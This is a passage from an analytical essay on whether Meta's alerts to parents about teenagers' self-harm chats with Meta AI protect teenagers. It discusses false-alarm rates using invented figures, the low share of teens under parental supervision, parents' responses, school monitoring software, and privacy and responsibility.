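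Publishing results is the easiest demand for Meta to meet. It already publishes its worldwide total of emergency referrals, and it could add the number of alerts and the median time from message to alert without identifying anyone. Hawley's demand would not have made the results public even if Meta had complied in full, because he asked for the records to go to his subcommittee.

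## Whether alerting parents protects teenagers

Meta alerts parents so that they can help a teenager who may be in danger. This works only if the teenager tells Meta AI something the parent doesn't know, Meta identifies the right conversations, a parent receives the alert, and the parent's response helps. Research supports the idea that parents are often unaware of the danger. The clearest weakness is that most teenagers probably have no parent supervising their account to receive an alert.

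### What parents don't know

Parents often don't know that their teenager has suicidal thoughts. Black reported for the American Academy of Pediatrics on a study of 5,137 young people aged 11 to 17 and their parents. Half of the parents were unaware of their teenager's thoughts of suicide, and more than three quarters were unaware of recurrent thoughts of death. *Discordance Between Thoughts of Death and Suicidal Ideation Among Latinx Youth* found a similar pattern in Latino families in the US. About 13% of the young people reported thoughts of killing themselves, and in roughly six out of ten of those cases the caregiver did not know.

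When parents in the larger study reported that their child had suicidal thoughts, 48.4% of the adolescents denied it, according to Psychiatric News (2019). Some of those parents were probably mistaken, but some of the teenagers may have been hiding their thoughts from the researchers, and teenagers who do that may hide them from a chatbot too.

Some people find a chatbot easier to talk to. Samaritans, a British suicide prevention charity, consulted a panel of people with relevant personal experience for its *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing* (2026). Panel members described chatbots as private, always available and less judgmental than people.

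The best evidence on how often parents learn something new from an alert comes from MMGuardian, a paid app that scans a child's texts, web browsing and social media. *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* (Burke, Bettis and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 217 American parents who had just received a suicide alert from the app. For 32% of them, the alert was the first they had heard of a possible risk of suicide or self-harm. Many of the rest already had reason to worry, since almost two thirds of all the children were in mental health treatment.

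Parents who pay for such an app probably watch for trouble more closely than most, so Meta's free alerts might surprise a larger share of the parents who receive them. An alert can also help a parent who already knows about the problem, if the danger has just increased.

### How often an alert would be right

Meta has not published its error rates, and a hypothetical example shows why they matter. Suppose the software checks the conversations of one million supervised teenagers, of whom 1,000 are at risk. If it flags 90% of those at risk and 0.5% of the rest, it flags 900 teenagers correctly and 4,995 wrongly.

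That produces 900 correct flags and 4,995 false ones, which means about 85% of the flagged teenagers are not at risk. Teenagers who are not at risk outnumber the others by 999 to one, so even a tiny error rate among them can produce more false flags than correct ones.

Reviewers then read the flagged chats. If they dismiss 80% of the false flags and 5% of the correct ones, Meta sends 855 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so slightly under half are correct. The parents of another 145 teenagers at risk get no alert, because the software missed 100 of the teenagers and reviewers dismissed the flags for 45.

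Reviewers who follow Meta's rule of alerting when in doubt will dismiss fewer flags, both false and correct. Suppose they dismiss only 40% of the false flags and 1% of the correct ones.

| Invented example | Correct | False | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags from the software | 900 | 4,995 | 15% |
| Alerts after strict review | 855 | 999 | 46% |
| Alerts after review that errs towards alerting | 891 | 2,997 | 23% |

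The cautious rule finds 36 more teenagers at risk but produces 1,998 more false alarms, about 55 for each extra teenager found. That may be worthwhile if a false alarm leads to nothing worse than an awkward conversation. It looks less worthwhile if some false alarms lead to punishment or teach teenagers who are well now to stay silent if they later need help.

The results also depend heavily on how common the risk is. If 10,000 of the million teenagers were at risk, the same software and the stricter reviewers would produce 8,550 correct alerts and 990 false ones, so about 90% of the alerts would be correct. Either number of at-risk teenagers could be realistic, depending on what counts as risk. Burke and colleagues cite federal data in which about 20% of US high school students had seriously considered suicide, but far fewer are in immediate danger on a given day.

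There is little real evidence to replace the invented rates. Research that Samaritans cites suggests common chatbots respond better to low and high suicide risk than to the levels in between. If Meta's detection software has the same weakness, it will perform poorly on the ambiguous conversations Meta wrote its rule for.

MMGuardian also accepts more false alarms in order to miss fewer cases. Burke and colleagues used a screening question to exclude parents whom the alert had not worried. About a quarter of the 290 who completed most of the survey still reported no concern at all, and the researchers excluded them too, leaving 217. Those parents had received an average of 15 suicide alerts since subscribing, and one or more had received 200. Nobody has tested whether repeated alerts make parents more anxious or lead them to stop paying attention.

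Parents using MMGuardian could apparently see enough of the flagged material to dismiss an alert that was about slang or another child. Meta's alerts don't show parents enough to do this, so false alarms will be harder to recognise.

### How many parents Meta can reach

Meta does not publish the share of teenagers under supervision, and the only specific figure is from the end of 2022. Fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had turned supervision on by then, according to unnamed people who spoke to The Washington Post and were quoted by Social Media Today. The Washington Post's *Meta says its parental controls protect kids. But hardly anyone uses them* also reported that child safety experts inside the company had long warned against relying on such tools.

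Meta announced in May 2026 that US enrolment in parental supervision had doubled (Mathur, 2026, *Meta gives parents more visibility into teens’ Instagram algorithms*). If the share of teenagers enrolled was still just under 10% a year earlier, doubling would have brought it to around 20%. The share may have started higher, because Meta introduced Teen Accounts in the meantime, but most teenagers are probably still unsupervised.

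The 2026 trials did not establish what percentage of teenagers' accounts had parental controls turned on. Instagram's Adam Mosseri testified in August that he couldn't recall whether Meta had ever disclosed that figure, according to SBS.

The same testimony showed how few people may use an optional safety tool. In 2021 Mosseri had written that more than 90% of teenagers who set Instagram's reminders to take a break kept them on. He admitted in court that Meta had not disclosed that only 1% or 2% of accounts used the reminders. A former employee told the jury that he had raised the low figures internally and his manager had told him not to worry, according to The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default*.

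Default settings reach far more teenagers than parental supervision does. Meta reports that 97% of 13- to 15-year-olds on Instagram have kept the default restrictions, no doubt partly because they need a parent's permission to loosen them. Meta could not turn on supervision by default, because it would first have to identify each teenager's parent.

Low enrolment in parental supervision would matter more than the reviewers' strictness. Suppose the million teenagers in the invented example are all of Meta's teenage users and only 10% have a supervising parent. With strict review, Meta would alert the parents of about 86 of the 1,000 teenagers at risk. The cautious rule would raise that to 89. Doubling the share of supervised teenagers to 20%, with strict review, would raise it to 171.

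Even these figures hold only if supervised teenagers are as likely as others to be at risk and to confide in Meta AI. Teenagers who fear their parents, or barely speak to them, seem less likely to accept supervision.

Parents seem to read alerts quickly. About 70% of those in the MMGuardian study opened theirs within five minutes. If parents open Meta's alerts as fast, any long delay will come from Meta's review. At night, a parent may be the only adult who knows about the alert. GoGuardian's *Parent Guardian Communication Resources*, a guide for families that use a school monitoring product, warns that neither the school nor the company will be able to call 911 for them after hours.

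### What parents do after an alert

Most of the parents Burke and colleagues surveyed described sensible responses. They commonly told their child they loved them, talked to learn more, and acknowledged the child's feelings. About 76% asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Parents sometimes avoid the question because they fear planting the idea. The researchers call that belief mistaken, and a parent who doesn't ask cannot judge how serious the danger is.

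About a third of the parents searched the home for potentially lethal items or locked them away, which is an effective way to reduce the risk of suicide. Punishing the child was among the least common responses, and so was calling 911 or going to an emergency room.

Other responses were less helpful. About a quarter of the parents did not ask about suicide, although all of them were worried. Nearly a third restricted the child's phone or other device, which a teenager may experience as punishment for having suicidal thoughts. A few reminded the child how good their life was.

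Parents thought the alert had improved their overall relationship with the child in 62% of cases and made no difference in 35%. But about a quarter thought it had damaged the child's trust in them.

These results are better evidence of the ways willing parents can respond than of whether their children became safer. Burke and colleagues did not question the children, follow the families over time or compare them with families that got no alert. The parents had chosen to pay for monitoring and then to answer a survey about suicide, and more than half had experienced suicidal thoughts themselves. The researchers also cite evidence that many young people remember telling their parents as a bad experience, and they warn that this can increase the risk and discourage a teenager from speaking up again.

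Broader research links parental involvement to a lower risk of self-harm and suicide attempts. Burke and colleagues describe a study that followed more than 6,000 children from birth, in which closer parental monitoring predicted less self-harm. In a 2021 survey of over 17,000 US high school students, those who reported close parental monitoring also reported fewer suicide attempts.

*Parenting and adolescent suicidal behavior* (Shidhaye, 2021) discusses survey data from 52 countries on adolescents aged 12 to 15. Suicidal behaviour was less common among those who felt their parents understood their problems, kept track of their schoolwork and free time, and respected their privacy. An alert gives parents more information but reduces the teenager's privacy somewhat, and it does not directly help parents understand the teenager's problems.

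None of these studies can separate the effect of monitoring from that of a close family. Children who get on well with their parents may accept more monitoring and also be less likely to consider suicide. Paying attention to a child over several years is also quite different from receiving a notification from Instagram.

### What schools have found with similar software

American schools have used self-harm detection for longer than Meta has. Their software scans what students type on school devices and accounts, and usually alerts staff. One supplier, Bark, also alerts parents. *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* reports that Bark reaches more than 2,600 school districts and five million children.

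The most favourable result concerns GoGuardian Beacon, a rival product. *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* compared youth suicide rates in 65 US counties with sustained use of Beacon and 1,236 counties without it, from 2018 to 2022. The rates were similar before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022 the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties, and the difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for population and region.

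If Beacon caused that difference, it saved many lives. But schools that buy such software may also hire more counsellors, and the pandemic may have affected the two groups of counties differently. A county's suicide rate also includes young people whose schools did not use Beacon. The researchers acknowledge that they could draw only limited conclusions about cause. GoGuardian, which sells Beacon, also appears to have been involved in the research, since it introduces the same findings on its website with "We analyzed".

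Even if school alerts protect students, Meta's alerts might not have the same effect. A school can send a counsellor to see the student that day and then call home, whereas Meta leaves the whole response to a parent.

The American Academy of Pediatrics says in *Monitoring Software for Suicide Risk in Schools* (updated January 2025) that there is not enough data to know how well monitoring software identifies students at risk of suicide. People at a Missouri school told a New York Times reporter that false alarms were common. Software had flagged students there for text messages about hunting trips and for research into the Ku Klux Klan, according to Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides* (2024).

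*The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes how Alongside, a wellness chatbot for schools, checks for false alarms. When its software detects a possible risk, the chatbot tells the student that it is concerned and asks whether it has understood correctly. If the student confirms a serious problem, the chatbot asks questions to measure the severity, gives a crisis line and helps the student write a safety plan, while the system notifies school staff. If the student says no, a clinician reviews the chat within 24 hours.

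Meta could borrow two parts of this design. Asking the teenager would clear up some ambiguous remarks before a parent heard about them, and a stated time limit would let families know how long a review might take. A frightened teenager might deny everything, so a person would still need to check denials, as Alongside's clinicians do.

### Whether an alert could do harm

Meta's search alerts drew sharp criticism when the company announced them in February. Andy Burrows, chief executive of the Molly Rose Foundation, feared that "forced disclosures could do more harm than good" and that the notifications would leave parents panicked and unprepared, according to the BBC's *Instagram to alert parents if teens search for self-harm and suicide content*. The foundation is a British charity set up by the family of Molly Russell, who died by suicide at 14 after viewing self-harm material on platforms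 including Instagram. Her father, Ian Russell, asked people to imagine getting such a message at work and doubted that advice from Meta would help a parent in that moment.

The MMGuardian study partly addresses these concerns. The parents in it were nervous and sad, and many blamed themselves, but few panicked in ways that would obviously hurt the child. But they were unusually prepared, and a parent with no experience of mental illness might react more as Russell fears. Better guidance would help both kinds of parent. Vicki Shotbolt, who runs the British organisation Parent Zone, supported the search alerts, saying that parents need information to help their children, according to City AM's *Instagram to alert parents over teens’ harmful searches*.

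John Ackerman, a clinical expert, said after the July launch that such alerts risked becoming "lip service" unless they were easy to use and led to real action (The Next Web's *Meta will alert parents to teens’ self-harm chats with its AI* (2026)). Meta could check this by asking parents what they did after an alert and teenagers whether it helped.

For some teenagers, a parent is the wrong person to tell. A boy may be suicidal because his father hits him, or because he is gay and expects his family to throw him out. The American Academy of Pediatrics warns that software alerts can force LGBTQ+ students to reveal their identity to caregivers or school staff. This could affect many of the teenagers who trigger alerts, since parents in the MMGuardian study described 13% of the children as transgender or gender diverse.

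Leaving the teenager's words out of the alert reduces this danger, because the boy's father would learn that his son may be at risk but not why. However, he will immediately ask why, and an abusive parent can do harm without knowing the answer. Making supervision optional protects some of these teenagers, because they can refuse or end it, but a controlling parent may not let them choose freely.

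A safer system would let reviewers withhold an alert when the chat suggests danger at home and send the teenager to a helpline or child protection service instead. California's Adam's Law includes such an exception for notices to parents. A teenager could also name another adult in advance, such as an aunt or a school counsellor.

### Privacy and the case for an exception

Larry Magid of ConnectSafely defends the alerts as a justified exception to teenagers' right to privacy. Meta keeps the exception narrow by not showing parents the conversation. ConnectSafely adds that no technology can replace caring adults.

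A counsellor may keep a teenager's confidences but will usually break them to prevent serious harm, and a good counsellor explains that limit at the start. Meta's alerts follow the same principle, so their fairness depends partly on how clearly Meta warns teenagers about them.

The reviewers also affect how narrow the exception is. Under a cautious rule, Meta will tell parents about many teenagers who are in no danger. Its staff or contractors will also read every conversation that the software flags, including those that never lead to an alert. In the invented example, they would read the private chats of 5,895 teenagers, of whom 4,995 were not at risk.

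Schools face the same objection. The American Academy of Pediatrics passes on advice that they tell students and families what the monitoring software tracks, who can see the information, and how the school will use and store it. That advice would also suit Meta. Most parents, teachers and school administrators support this kind of monitoring, while students' attitudes are mixed, according to *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*.

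Teenagers who dislike the alerts can avoid them by leaving supervision, opening WhatsApp or using another company's chatbot. Some probably will if they find chatbots easy to confide in because of the privacy. A teenager who moves to a less careful product could end up worse off than before the alerts. Nobody has measured how many teenagers avoid the alerts, although Meta could check whether supervised teenagers end supervision or stop using Meta AI after their parents receive one. The risk is a reason to improve other chatbots too, and it does not cancel the benefit to teenagers who keep using Meta AI under supervision.

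Magid's support carries less weight because he is not fully independent of Meta. He has disclosed in newspaper columns that ConnectSafely received money from Facebook and other technology companies, and the organisation joined Facebook's safety advisory board when the company created it in 2009. Neither Meta (2026) nor ConnectSafely's article on the alerts mentions these ties, so it is unclear whether the funding continues.

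Meta also quotes the psychologist Ji-yeon Lee in its announcement without saying whether she was one of the 75 clinicians who reviewed its chatbot or whether the company paid them. The two endorsements are not an outside evaluation, though none of this makes Magid's argument wrong.

### Who should be responsible

Some critics accept that parents should know but object that the alerts shift responsibility from Meta to parents. The Molly Rose Foundation accused Instagram of still recommending harmful material about depression and suicide to vulnerable young people, and said the announcement of the search alerts "passes the buck to parents", according to Briefly's *Instagram to alert parents if teens search for self-harm and suicide content*.

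Fairplay made a similar case against the chatbot alerts on the day they launched. In its *Statement on Meta AI Teen Self-Harm Alerts to Supervising Parents* (2026), staff attorney Brendan Bouffard called the alerts a step in the right direction but argued that a company serious about preventing suicide would stop designing chatbots to encourage compulsive use and emotional attachment. He also pointed to an earlier Fairplay report that found two thirds of the safety tools for Instagram's Teen Accounts were ineffective or missing. Fairplay wants Congress to pass a chatbot bill that it helped two members introduce.

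Fairplay's earlier findings are a good reason to test the alerts, but they concern different tools and cannot show that the alerts fail. Meta can both make its chatbot safer and warn parents. Teenagers who are already suicidal will still confide in a well-designed chatbot, and someone who can be with them in person may need to know.

The critics are right that an alert comes late. By the time a mother learns that her daughter is in danger, the chatbot may already have made things worse, and the alert doesn't include what the chatbot said. She may then blame herself for something the product did. Among the negative thoughts that Burke and colleagues measured, parents agreed most strongly with "I am responsible".
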